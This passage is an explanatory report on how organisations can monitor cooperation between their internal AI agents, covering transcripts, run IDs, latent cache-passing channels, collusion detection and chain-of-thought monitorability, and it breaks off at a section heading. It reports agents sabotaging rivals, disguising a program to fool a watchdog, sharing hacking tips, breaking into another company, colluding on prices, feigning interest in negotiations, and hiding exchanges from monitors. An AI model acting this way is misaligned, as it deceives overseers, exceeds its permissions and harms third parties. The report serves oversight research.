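# Monitoring cooperation between AI agents inside the organisations that run them

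## How AI agents come to work together inside an organisation

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, taking many actions towards a task. Companies that develop AI now run large numbers of these agents on their own computers to write software, run experiments and look for security flaws. The agents often exchange messages, files and tasks. Two agents cooperate when they adjust their actions to help each other reach a result. Monitoring cooperation means finding out which agents are cooperating and what they exchange, early enough and clearly enough for the people responsible to step in.

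In August 2026, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering work on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the figure as over 30,000. Both accounts rely on the company's own count, which does not show how many of the agents work with one another. 30,000 agents can form about 450 million pairs, so no overseer will find the cooperating ones by reading their work side by side.

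### Agents, transcripts and monitors

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. To turn it into an agent, engineers wrap it in a program, usually called scaffolding, that gives it a task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a way to send messages. The model writes a request to use a tool. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far and returns it all to the model, which writes its next request. This loop continues until the task is finished or something stops the run. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, acknowledges that the line between an "AI agent" and an "AI system" is not always clear. The loop is a workable test, by which a chatbot that answers one question is not an agent but the same model left for six hours with a command line is.

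A transcript is the stored record of one agent's run. It contains the agent's instructions, its actions, their results and, where the organisation keeps it, the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an account of experiments with groups of agents, includes a fragment that shows why written planning matters. An agent running the model Opus 4.6 was competing with other agents for control of a server. It planned to make its own program, which used the language Rust, report itself as "typescript", so that a rival's watchdog program would take it for its own. The agent's word for this was "camouflage". Someone who had only the commands would have seen a program with the wrong label and might well have put it down to a bug. (The converse also holds. A model can act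 on considerations that its written reasoning leaves out, so a harmless-looking chain of thought does not prove a harmless purpose.)

The 2026 International AI Safety Report calls for monitoring agents' chains of thought for signs of unsafe plans before the agents act on them, as Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* notes. People at a large company cannot read that much, so they rely on monitors, which are programs, usually other AI models, that read agents' activity and flag what people should look at. Some monitors check an action before it takes effect and can stop it, while offline monitoring reviews the activity afterwards.

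A company can run one trained model as thousands of agents, because the model is a very large set of numbers that can be copied like any other file. Each run starts from its own instructions and builds up its own transcript, so two agents running on the same model share no memory unless something carries it from one to the other. Hammond and colleagues point out that copying also makes models economical to develop, since a developer can spread the vast cost of training over millions of instances.

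According to Anthropic, AI agents differ only in their context, scaffolding and underlying model, and they tend to act alike when these match. In one experiment, 30 agents came online together to build a game. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work on the code, and 18 of them named theirs "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic's explanation is that similar agents in the same situation make the same choice, though an investigator who found those branches might suspect that the agents had planned it.

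### Cooperation that people design

The simplest arrangement is delegation, in which a lead agent divides a task, starts helper agents, gives each a written assignment and collects the results. To the lead agent, a helper works much like any other tool. It takes a prompt and returns an answer or a file. Anthropic reports that agents work together efficiently this way, but have trouble when they must treat one another as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy.

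Delegation also makes part of an overseer's job easier, because the lead agent's transcript contains both the assignment and the helper's answer. The steps the helper took in between are recorded only in the helper's transcript, so someone who reads only the lead agent's transcript sees how the helper described its work but can't see the work itself.

Agents working as peers usually communicate through a forum or a shared code repository, where each agent proposes changes that others can merge into the common version. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic project from April 2026 in which nine agents worked in parallel on an open-ended problem in AI safety. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings through a common forum. Over 800 cumulative hours, and with roughly $18,000 of computing, they recovered 97% of the performance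 gap on the task, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. This is the company's own demonstration on one problem, but it shows why a company would want its agents to communicate with each other.

In a larger experiment, Anthropic gave each of 45 agents its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), access to a shared forum and the same instruction to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each submitted vulnerability was new and valid. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Agents that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

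Per token, the group found three times as many vulnerabilities as the independent agents. But about half of the group's finds lay outside the core directories where the researchers had told the independent agents to look, and inside those directories the two methods did about equally well. Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both sets. Cooperation therefore changed what the agents looked at more than how efficiently they searched. The cooperating agents built their own tools, specialised in particular types of vulnerability and went wherever they expected to find most.

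Designers can also impose a chain of command. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game in a shared repository, it named one agent CEO in one version of the instructions and told the rest to take assignments from it. In another version it prescribed which teams to form, and in a third it told the agents only to form teams and work together. The choice of instructions made little difference, and the games were bad in every version. An overseer should probably not assume that the structure set out in a prompt describes how the agents divided the work.

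### Cooperation that arises from shared infrastructure

In each arrangement described so far, a designer chose where the agents would interact and could therefore record what happened there. Agents also come into contact without such a design, because they use the same servers, files and queues. Anything through which one agent can affect the information available to another is a channel, even if nobody built it for messages.

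AI agents can start working together with little prompting, as one of Anthropic's experiments shows. Three agents, each on its own virtual machine, were told to rewrite the same program on a fourth machine, each in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed, and they found out from the damage the others caused. With every model tested, the agents soon came to believe that the others were obstructing them on purpose and turned to sabotage. They disabled one another's accounts and ran scripts that found and killed competing processes. In some runs, though, the agents worked out that they were all following incompatible instructions. They then apologised and agreed a truce through text files and commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to code changes, and asked for a human to intervene.

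Nobody had set up those notes for negotiation. Agents in training at OpenAI went further and created their own message board. According to OODA Loop's *What Happened*, a sharply critical commentary, they used it to share information on how to hack and cheat.

Agents that come into contact through shared infrastructure do not necessarily cooperate. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other means to coordinate. They set up programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. The problem was a lack of coordination, though to an outside observer it might look like a coordinated attack on the queue.

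### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort such failures by two considerations: whether people want the agents to cooperate, and how far the agents' objectives coincide.

Miscoordination happens when agents that share an objective fail to act together on it. Sharing an objective means that they win or lose together, as team-mates do, so two agents competing for a prize only one can win do not qualify. Hammond and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with two versions of GPT-3.5, one trained further on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Both aimed to clear the road, but together they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Hammond and colleagues expect such problems to ease as models get better at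 communicating and at reasoning about others.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean any outcome, among agents whose objectives partly overlap, that could be improved for at least one agent without making another worse off. This includes wars, lawsuits and the exhaustion of a fishery. It can also happen among agents within one company, because an agent takes its objective from its instructions, and two teams can easily issue instructions that clash. Hammond and colleagues name a single owner with several agents on a joint task as perhaps the most likely setting for shared objectives, but the fight over the server is a reason not to rely on a single owner to ensure them.

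Hammond and colleagues define collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and note that the classic examples involve secrecy and a victim. The term is best reserved for cooperation against the interests of the people the agents work for, or of third parties, because a broader definition would include every unauthorised exchange of notes.

Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight AI agents, acting as sellers, colluded. Each paid the same wholesale price and sought to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct means of communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny through the public price board.

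That second result affects what an overseer can prove. Lawyers and economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they do not. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will hold for AI agents. Two agents' decisions can match because one agent informed the other or because a common cause shaped both. Copies of one model share many such causes (the 18 identical branch names are a harmless example). Matching behaviour is therefore weak evidence that agents communicated, and the absence of messages does not show that they are acting independently.

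Another reason to take collusion seriously inside an AI company is that many proposals for keeping AI safe use one model to check another, and Hammond and colleagues observe that these proposals depend on the models not cooperating. This concern applies to any monitor that is itself an AI model, perhaps a copy of the one it watches. Conflict and collusion, unlike miscoordination, could also get worse as models become more capable.

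### How internal use differs from a public product

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The term can also usefully cover any organisation that runs agents on its own systems, as well as runs in research, training and testing. According to the paper, internal systems may have different safeguards from public ones and wider permissions, staff and other AI systems may have privileged access to them, and companies may use them for especially valuable work such as AI research. Stix and colleagues found no public evidence on whether companies applied less scrutiny to internal systems, but some has since appeared.

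An agent can expose only the data it can access, but inside a company that can be a great deal. Tech Policy Press reports that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

*AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), citing an Anthropic risk report, describes a safeguard that failed for almost a year. From May 2025 to April 2026, a classifier meant to intercept dangerous biological content never ran on a system for collecting feedback from contractors. The system covered about 50,000 people and 133 million conversations. A setting meant for internal testing had turned off the blocking and, inadvertently, the logs in which the classifier tagged suspicious traffic. Anthropic later scanned the stored conversations with another model, had people check 62 that the scan had flagged as high-risk, and found no misuse that gave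 attackers practical help. These were conversations with people, not between agents, but one setting had disabled both the blocking and the logs that could have revealed the problem, and Anthropic could check for misuse afterwards only because it had kept the conversations.

Outsiders see little of this. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, executives elsewhere in the industry publicly called for details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes OpenAI's president deflecting journalists' questions while the company conducted its own review. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* finds that what Anthropic and OpenAI publish is not enough for outsiders to judge how well their offline monitoring works overall.

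Access for outsiders is slowly improving. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic to analyse how fast the company is developing AI. Anthropic redacted much of the analysis, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check.

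The people who must judge whether agents are cooperating properly are mostly the people who run them. They have two questions to answer. The first is whether the cooperation was allowed, meaning that those responsible permitted it and provided the channels for it. The second is whether a person with the records can understand what the agents exchanged, what it was for and what it led to. Cooperation can pass one of these tests and fail the other. The agents that ended their fight over a server used a channel that nobody had provided for that purpose, but anyone can read their apologies. The 45 agents that hunted for vulnerabilities had a forum from the researchers and instructions to use it, but their authorised work ran to 27 million tokens, which may be more than any person can follow.

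## What makes cooperation between agents intelligible to people

Cooperation between agents is intelligible when a person with the records can tell what the agents exchanged, what the exchange was for, and what it led to. An overseer can easily know one of these without the others. Suppose one agent writes to another, "Port 8080 is open." Anyone can read the message, but it could be a routine status note or a tip about a way past a firewall, depending on what the sender was trying to do. Whether it mattered depends on what the receiver did next.

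The definition refers to a person with the records, so the same exchange can be intelligible in one organisation but not in another that stored less. Volume also matters, because a person reading 250 words a minute, at roughly three-quarters of a word per token, would need about 1,350 hours to read the 27 million tokens from Anthropic's 45 vulnerability-hunting agents.

### Permission and intelligibility

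Crossing permission with intelligibility gives four cases. The classification is new here and does not come from the works discussed below.

Ordinary delegation is both permitted and intelligible, provided that someone has the transcripts of both the lead agent and the helper.

Even permitted cooperation is unintelligible to people if engineers build a team whose agents exchange numbers instead of words. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of four agents in which only the last produces text. The other three pass on their internal states.

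The truce that Anthropic's feuding agents reached in text files and commit messages was intelligible, but nobody had permitted it.

The remaining case, cooperation that is neither permitted nor intelligible, is the worst for an overseer, and the clearest example so far is artificial. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) simulated auctions in which some bidders conspired to keep prices low. The conspirators passed a coded internal state to one another, while the public record contained only ordinary bids. The researchers planted the code themselves, so the experiment does not show that agents would cooperate this way unprompted.

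Readable cooperation can therefore be what an organisation most wants to prevent. A monitor that looked only for strange or garbled text would have flagged none of the messages in which the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game fixed prices. When agents do something forbidden in plain English, the people responsible can read it and stop it. Permitted cooperation in an unreadable form needs a different remedy. There may be nothing to stop, but someone has to change either the form of the messages or the records that the organisation keeps of them.

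### Measuring what an outsider misses

Information theory provides a measure for the question of what the agents exchanged. Let X be what the sender knows and M the message it sends. The mutual information between them is

I(X;M) = Σ p(x,m) · log₂ [ p(x,m) / ( p(x) · p(m) ) ]

where the sum runs over every combination of a state x and a message m. Here p(x,m) is the probability that the two occur together, while p(x) and p(m) are the probabilities of each on its own. If the message has nothing to do with what the sender knows, p(x,m) equals p(x) · p(m), every logarithm is zero and so is the total. The more the message narrows down the state, the larger the total becomes. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.

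Suppose a server is equally likely to be idle, busy, broken or under observation. One agent knows which, and tells its partner with one of four invented words: "kip", "tor", "mav" or "sel". Each state has its own word, so four combinations of state and word each occur with probability 1/4, and the other twelve never occur. For each of the four, p(x) · p(m) is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The ratio of 1/4 to 1/16 is 4, and its base-2 logarithm is 2. Summing over the four combinations gives 4 × 1/4 × 2 = 2 bits, the amount of information needed to identify one of four equally likely states.

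The partner has the code list and recovers the state every time, while an outsider who sees "tor" without the list can only guess, and is right 25% of the time. This gap of 75 percentage points is what an overseer should care about.

The message would still carry 2 bits about the state if the agent had written "busy" in English, but the outsider would then score 100% too. Mutual information between state and message therefore does not show the gap by itself. To express the gap in bits, let K be the code list. Four words can be matched to four states in 24 ways. For an outsider who considers all 24 equally likely, the word and the state are independent, so I(X;M) is zero. For someone who knows the list, the mutual information is I(X;M|K), which is 2 bits. The gap is the difference between the two, which is 2 bits for the code and zero for plain English.

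Complete logs can let an outsider decode a fixed private code between agents. If the logs show the state of the server each time the agent sent a word, an outsider who has seen three different words in use can fill in the whole list of words and their meanings. A code that changes with every message, on a schedule that only the agents know, is harder to decode this way.

Real messages are much harder to measure than invented words. They may be long texts or arrays of thousands of numbers, and nobody can list everything a sender might know. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, estimate how much a message reveals about one fact, whether the sender's own answer to a problem is correct. They treat the result as a lower bound, because the number of samples limits the estimate. A message with a low figure may still contain a lot of information about something that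 nobody tested.

### Whether anyone is listening

An informative message may still have no effect. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) separates two conditions for communication. An agent shows positive signaling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and the receiving agent shows positive listening if the message changes its behaviour.

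Lowe and colleagues found that signaling can develop even when no agent responds to the signals. They trained pairs of small neural networks, by trial and error, to play simple games. Each network chose an action, and a table of payoffs determined both networks' rewards. Before acting, the networks could send each other symbols without losing any reward. The table changed at random every round, so each network could benefit from knowing what the other would do.

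Lowe and colleagues found signaling, which they measured as the mutual information between a player's message and its own next action. It came to 0.202 in games with two actions per player. Anyone inspecting the logs would have concluded that the players were announcing their moves. The researchers then trained new players, replacing their messages with random symbols before the other player saw them. The original messages were still almost as informative about the sender's next action, at 0.198, even though the other player never saw them.

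This happened because each player used the same layers of its network to choose an action and a symbol. The layers learned to sort situations by the best action, so the symbols reflected that sorting. When the researchers used a separate network for messages, the figure fell to 0.028.

Lowe and colleagues proposed a direct test for listening, which they called the causal influence of communication. They hold the situation fixed, change the message and measure how much the receiver's probabilities of choosing each action change. The influence was within 2% of the value that means no effect in 89.3% of the smallest games and 99.9% of games with eight actions per player.

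Correlations between one agent's messages and the other agent's actions are not a reliable substitute for the intervention. In an example from Lowe and colleagues, one player always announces its move truthfully, and the other consults the payoff table and picks the best reply. Because the tables are random, the best reply to any given announcement is each of the two actions half the time. Averaged over many rounds, the correlation is zero, even though the second player relies on every message.

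*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review, adopts the same distinction and warns that a receiver may ignore even informative messages. Logs of messages and actions can therefore suggest that agents worked together, but they rarely settle whether they did. A firmer test is to restore the receiver to its state just before the message arrived, change the message, and run the agent again several times. This is possible only if the organisation has kept enough data to restore that state. The test also doesn't work when agents collude without messages, as Anthropic's sellers did once they had only a price board.

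A careless intervention can also mislead. Lowe and colleagues point out that neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so blanking out a message may hurt the receiver's performance even if the message contained nothing useful. Replacing the message with another that looks equally normal is better.

Researchers can use tests of signaling to study what agents exchanged and tests of causal influence to study what the exchange led to, but neither kind of test measures the purpose of the exchange.

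### Negotiators that drifted away from English

Agents trained on human writing start out with a language that people understand. Further training can make that language harder to understand, as researchers found long before the current generation of agents. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained models to bargain over a few books, hats and balls. Each negotiator had its own values for the items and could not see the other's. The models first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then practised against another model and learned from their scores.

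During this practice, Lewis and colleagues updated only one of the two models. When they had tried updating both, the pair diverged from human language, very likely because the score depended on the deal and did not reward English. If two models change together, any string of words that both come to associate with an offer works as well as a proper sentence. A fixed partner that has learned only from people cannot pick up a new dialect. To limit the drift further, the researchers returned to imitating human dialogues after every four rounds of learning from scores.

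Even so, some drift remained. Lewis and colleagues measured it using perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts what a person wrote next. Perplexity rose from 5.47 for the model that only imitated people to 5.86 for the one that had also practised. The change is small, and Lewis and colleagues note that it may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. All of their models could still negotiate with people.

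The same experiment shows that a reader can understand every word of a negotiation and still be wrong about what an agent wants, even when the agent's English has not drifted. Some models, without being designed to, feigned interest in an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could later "concede" it in exchange for something they wanted.

Agents that invent their own signals may not end up with a single language. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, describes agents that use a word in one sense when sending and another when receiving. It suggests that they have separate codes for particular combinations and conditions rather than a common language. Deciphering agent A's messages to agent B might then not help an overseer read B's replies.

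This older work is limited evidence about current agents, because the negotiators were tiny models that had learned a narrow game from a few thousand dialogues, and current agents start with a much better command of English. But training that rewards only the result still leaves the wording free to change. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 wrote to one another in abbreviated English, which is a reason to keep watching for such changes.

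### Passing internal states instead of words

Drift makes the words agents exchange harder to read, and a more recent line of research does away with the words altogether. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. The model uses the hidden state at the last layer to calculate the probability of each possible next token. At each layer it also computes two further lists for each token, a key and a value, which it uses to refer back to that token later. It stores the keys and values for everything it has read and written so far in a key-value cache, or KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

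Normally, a model's internal state stays inside the model, so to tell another agent something, the model must convert that state into tokens, which the other agent then converts into an internal state of its own. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of alternatives to text, Liu (2026) acknowledges that text is readable and works between different systems. But a message of limited length may leave out the sender's uncertainty and the other hypotheses it considered. Latent communication avoids the conversion to text by passing hidden states or caches directly.

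*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to pass information from one model's cache to a different model. Both models read the same question. A small network converts the first model's cache into a form the second can use and adds it to the second model's own cache. A gate at each layer controls whether the addition goes through. The researchers train only the converter and leave both models unchanged.

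The method saves time because the first model no longer has to write anything. In one pairing, the first model took 1,312 milliseconds to write 80 tokens of analysis in the text version, while combining the caches took 90 milliseconds. Fu and colleagues report that their method was 2.5 times faster than text on average and scored 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher, averaged over four multiple-choice benchmarks. But these models were very small. The receiver in the main experiments had 0.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

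LatentMAS, a team of agents built by Zou and colleagues, goes further because its agents also reason in this form. A planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence. Each of the first three takes the hidden state from its last layer, applies a simple mathematical correction and feeds the result back in as its next input, instead of the usual word. Results were best when an agent repeated this for around 40 to 80 steps. The system then copies the agent's entire cache and places it in front of the next agent's. Only the solver writes text. The agents run on the same model, and the method needs no extra training.

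Zou and colleagues compared this team with teams that had the same roles but communicated in text, across nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming. On average, LatentMAS was 2.8% more accurate when the agents worked in sequence and 4.6% more accurate when specialists reported to a summariser. It ran 4 to 4.3 times faster and produced 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens. The accuracy gains were uneven, and the text-based team did better on some tasks, but the reductions in time and tokens were much more consistent.

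A company with tens of thousands of agents pays for every token they write, so it would have a strong reason to adopt such a channel if doing so cut the bill by 70% with no loss of accuracy. The evidence comes from models of at most 14 billion parameters answering benchmark questions, and it may not carry over to large agents that work for hours with tools. But nothing in the design limits the method to small models.

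When four agents work in sequence and communicate through text, they leave four pieces of writing that an overseer can check against one another, whereas in LatentMAS they leave only one, at the end. Fu and colleagues list as an advantage of their method that models can share information without explicit text, which limits the exposure of its content and improves privacy. This also hides the content from the people responsible for the agents.

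Agents are unlikely to open such a channel by accident. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, note that passing caches requires the sender and receiver to use compatible versions of a model, unless someone trains a converter between them. An agent that has only a command line also can't normally reach its own cache, so somebody has to build the channel. An organisation can choose not to build it, or can insist on recording what passes through. This offers less protection where agents do AI research, because they may run models themselves and could have the access they need.

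### What the caches carry

Two groups found that improved scores are a poor guide to whether useful information passed between the agents. They tested this by replacing the caches with others, much as Lowe and colleagues had replaced symbols.

Zhang and Emu tested LatentMAS on competition mathematics with a model of 4 billion parameters. Accuracy was 15 percentage points higher when the receiver got the sender's message, a cache, than when it got no message. When they substituted a cache that the sender had produced while working on a different problem, accuracy was still 8.33 points higher, so only the remaining 6.67 points depended on the message being about the right problem. With a model twice as large, 8.13 points of a 10-point gain survived the substitution. The samples were small, at 60 and 40 problems, so the exact split is unreliable, but a good part of the benefit seems to have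 come from receiving any cache, even one from a different problem.

Cheng and colleagues ran a larger study and reached a similar conclusion. On standard benchmarks with models from the Qwen3 family, giving the receiver a cache from another question instead of the right one changed its score by less than 2.8 points. They chose that threshold because it is the full advantage claimed for LatentMAS over text when its agents work in sequence. On a set of medical questions, filling the cache with zeros lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 points, while giving it the wrong cache lowered it by 0.4. An investigator who had only tried zeros would have wrongly concluded that the receiver depended on the cache's content.

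Caches can still carry information. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave the sender four pairs of invented words and asked the receiver a four-way question that nobody could answer without them. The receiver saw only the question and the sender's cache. It got all 500 questions right in each of three rounds. When the sender had seen an irrelevant list of pairs, the receiver scored between 23.4% and 25.2%, about what it would get by guessing.

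The set-up resembles the example of the four code words, since choosing the right answer out of four takes 2 bits, and the receiver got those 2 bits every time. But the experiment measures only what the partner could read. The 25% is a receiver's score when the cache contains nothing useful, and Cheng and colleagues did not ask an outsider to read the caches.

In the same experiment, the receiver also got the cache from a different question. It used the cache's contents even when they were misleading. About 64% of its answers followed the wrong list, which reduced its accuracy to about 11%, well below chance.

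The channel's design also matters. In the same kind of test, Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of specific content through the converter released by Fu and colleagues, and only partial transfer through a third system, KVComm. So the receiver may make no use of a cache's content when it can solve the problem alone, yet depend on it completely when it cannot. An overseer should probably worry most about cases where one agent has information that another needs.

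### Translating internal states, or doing without a translation

Zou and colleagues offer a partial remedy with a debug mode that converts each agent's internal reasoning into readable text, intended for finding errors. They also compared their agents' hidden states on 300 medical questions with the representations of words that text-based agents wrote in answer to the same questions. The two occupied nearly the same region, which suggests that the hidden states encode meanings similar to those of the text.

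That is encouraging, but similar meaning on average does not show that a particular message has been translated faithfully. In the same paper, Zou and colleagues calculate that, under certain assumptions, reasoning in hidden states can be about 236 times as efficient as text for their 4-billion-parameter model, and 471 times for the 14-billion one. If one step really can hold as much as hundreds of words, a short translation must leave most of it out. That may not matter to a developer looking for an arithmetic slip, but someone who suspects the agents of hiding something would need to know what the translation had left out.

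Liu lists secure latent channels and protocols that mix text with internal states among the open problems. In a mixed protocol, agents might pass caches for speed and write a short message for the record. People could read the message, but they would still need a way to check that it matched the cache.

The auction experiments by Kaur and colleagues suggest that an overseer can learn a good deal without any translation. Their method stores each internal state that one agent passes to another, along with the receiver's next public action, under the same identifier. It then checks whether the state looks unusual compared with harmless traffic. It also compares the receiver's likely bids with those in a matched case where the system blocked the state or replaced it with a harmless one. Finally, it looks for unfamiliar internal features that might help a person interpret an alert.

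Kaur and colleagues report the monitor's performance as AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen case of collusion above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor would score 1. The monitor scored 0.993 when both agents ran on the same type of model and 0.854 when they ran on different types. Both scores combine collusion in plain text with collusion through hidden states, so they do not measure how well the monitor detects the hidden kind alone.

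In a separate test with up to 100 bidders, which counted only collusion through hidden states, the score stayed at or above 0.917. Detection relied almost entirely on comparing bids with and without the suspect state. That comparison alone scored a perfect 1, while the check for unusual-looking states scored between 0.5 and 0.667. The secret messages did not look especially strange, but their effect on the bids revealed them.

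There are good reasons not to expect such results in practice. The researchers used a single fixed code and told the receiver that a private message was coming. They also assumed that a matched harmless case would be available for every decision under review. Such a case is easy to construct in an auction with a short list of possible bids, but it is much less clear what would count as one for an agent several hours into a programming task. Still, an overseer can use the approach to find out what an exchange led to without first working out what the agents exchanged, and that may sometimes be enough for the overseer to step in.

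### Reasoning as evidence of purpose

An agent's chain of thought is often the best evidence of what an exchange between agents was for. Researchers call this reasoning monitorable to the extent that a monitor can learn from it what they want to know about the agent's behaviour.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) applies mutual information to this problem. If X is the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the final action or answer, the important quantity is I(Z;O|X), which is how much the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. This must be above zero for monitoring to succeed, because even careful reading can't help if the reasoning has no connection to the output.

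This is not enough, however. The paper also analyses the gap between an ideal monitor, which extracts everything the reasoning contains, and a practical one with limited abilities. Like the outsider faced with the four code words, a practical monitor may have all the information and still be unable to use it.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes how researchers test chain-of-thought monitoring. In one type of test, they put the same questions to a model with and without some outside influence, such as a hint at the answer to a science question, an instruction to get answers wrong on purpose, or a suggestion that pushes the model towards a mistaken moral judgement. They measure how the influence changes the model's behaviour. A separate monitor then reads the chain of thought, without seeing the final answer, and judges whether the influence shows in it.

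The paper compares 12 models to test whether monitorability correlates with a model's ability to follow instructions about how it writes its reasoning. The result varied with the instruction and the test. A company therefore can't rely on one convenient measurement to judge whether its agents' reasoning is a reliable guide to their behaviour.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail even when the model needs that reasoning to solve its task. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) showed this on hard prediction tasks in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They distinguish four levels of necessity and demonstrate failures at the lowest three. Reasoning may still be trustworthy at the highest level, but a model's need to write out its steps is evidently not enough to establish that they show what it is doing.

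Monitorability can also decline. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) follows earlier work in describing it as good fortune, and lists several ways to lose it. Developers may train a model under pressure from a monitor. They may accidentally let the chain of thought affect the model's grade in training. Even when they grade only the final output, habits learned there can spread to the chain of thought, because the same model writes both. Models may come to reason in hidden states and write nothing. The paper adds a cause of its own, a reward that fails to capture what the developers wanted.

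Some of these losses would be hard to notice from outside. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish an indicator for each of five conditions, all of which must hold for monitoring to work. The conditions form a chain, so if several indicators raise an alarm at once, the problem began at the earliest broken condition. The paper does not claim that its list is exhaustive, but every failure it found in the literature breaks at least one condition. It leaves the choice of test to the developer, which lets the measurements improve over time but may make different companies' figures hard to compare.

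When agents cooperate, the purpose of their joint effort may not appear in any one agent's chain of thought. Tests on a single model's reasoning do not address this difficulty. One agent may reason that it should ask another for a list of open ports, and the second may reason that it should be helpful and supply it. A third may find the list in a shared folder and reason about how to use it. Each agent's reasoning can be honest and complete and still look harmless. A reviewer would have to know that the three transcripts belong together and compare them to see what the list was for.

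## The records needed to show which agents worked together

A transcript covers one run and shows other runs only when the agent comes across them or their work. To tell which transcripts belong together, a reviewer therefore needs the organisation to have stored other records: an identity for each run, a link from each delegated task to the agent that assigned it, logs of messages and shared files, credentials that only one run uses, and log copies that agents cannot alter.

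Much of the thinking about such records comes from three papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses identifiers, monitoring and activity logs as ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. It focuses mainly on companies that run agents for customers, but it treats internal use as deployment too.

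### Runs and delegated tasks

A reviewer needs to know which run took an action, not just which model, because thousands of runs may use the same model. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance, which is roughly one session with its own context. The ID combines a part shared by all instances of a system with a part unique to the instance. Without the unique part, the log of 45 agents hunting for vulnerabilities would look like the log of a single agent.

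Runs can be hard to count because an engineer may save an agent's state and reload it the next day, or start two runs from the same saved state. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that a reloaded session keep its old ID, and that separate branches each get a new ID with a link to their common ancestor. An investigator needs that link because two branches have the same memory up to the split, so they may act alike afterwards without exchanging anything.

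The infrastructure has to attach the sender's ID to each message, because agents that sign their own messages can use another agent's name. In Anthropic's case of agents fighting over a server, one agent planned to disguise its program as a rival's, which shows that this threat can come from the agents themselves as well as from outside attackers.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for the data that programs report about their own activity, is the nearest thing to a common format for these records. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation such as a call to a model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include a field for an agent's ID but require it only "if applicable". The field can also hold the ID of a reusable assistant, such as a maths tutor, so two runs of that assistant may have the same ID. A separate conversation ID distinguishes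 sessions when one is available. An organisation that wants to distinguish runs would itself have to require a unique ID for each one.

The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), writing for the software company TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August.

The parent link records which agent assigned a task. It distinguishes planned delegation from unplanned contact between agents, and without it the records don't show what started a helper agent's run. OpenTelemetry has operations for creating and invoking agents, and a program can nest the helper's spans inside those of the agent that called it.

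Ancestor links are reliable only if agents delegate through the ordinary tool. An agent with a command line might call a model directly, or leave instructions in a file for a scheduled job. Chan and colleagues warned in *Visibility into AI Agents* that nobody had a method for determining when one agent had created another. Their paper on IDs acknowledges that users can also break the link by copying the text of an old session into a new one. Requiring the link before a run can start is probably safer. The system that launches runs and grants access to models can refuse any request that lacks the ID of a parent agent or a responsible person.

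### Messages and shared objects

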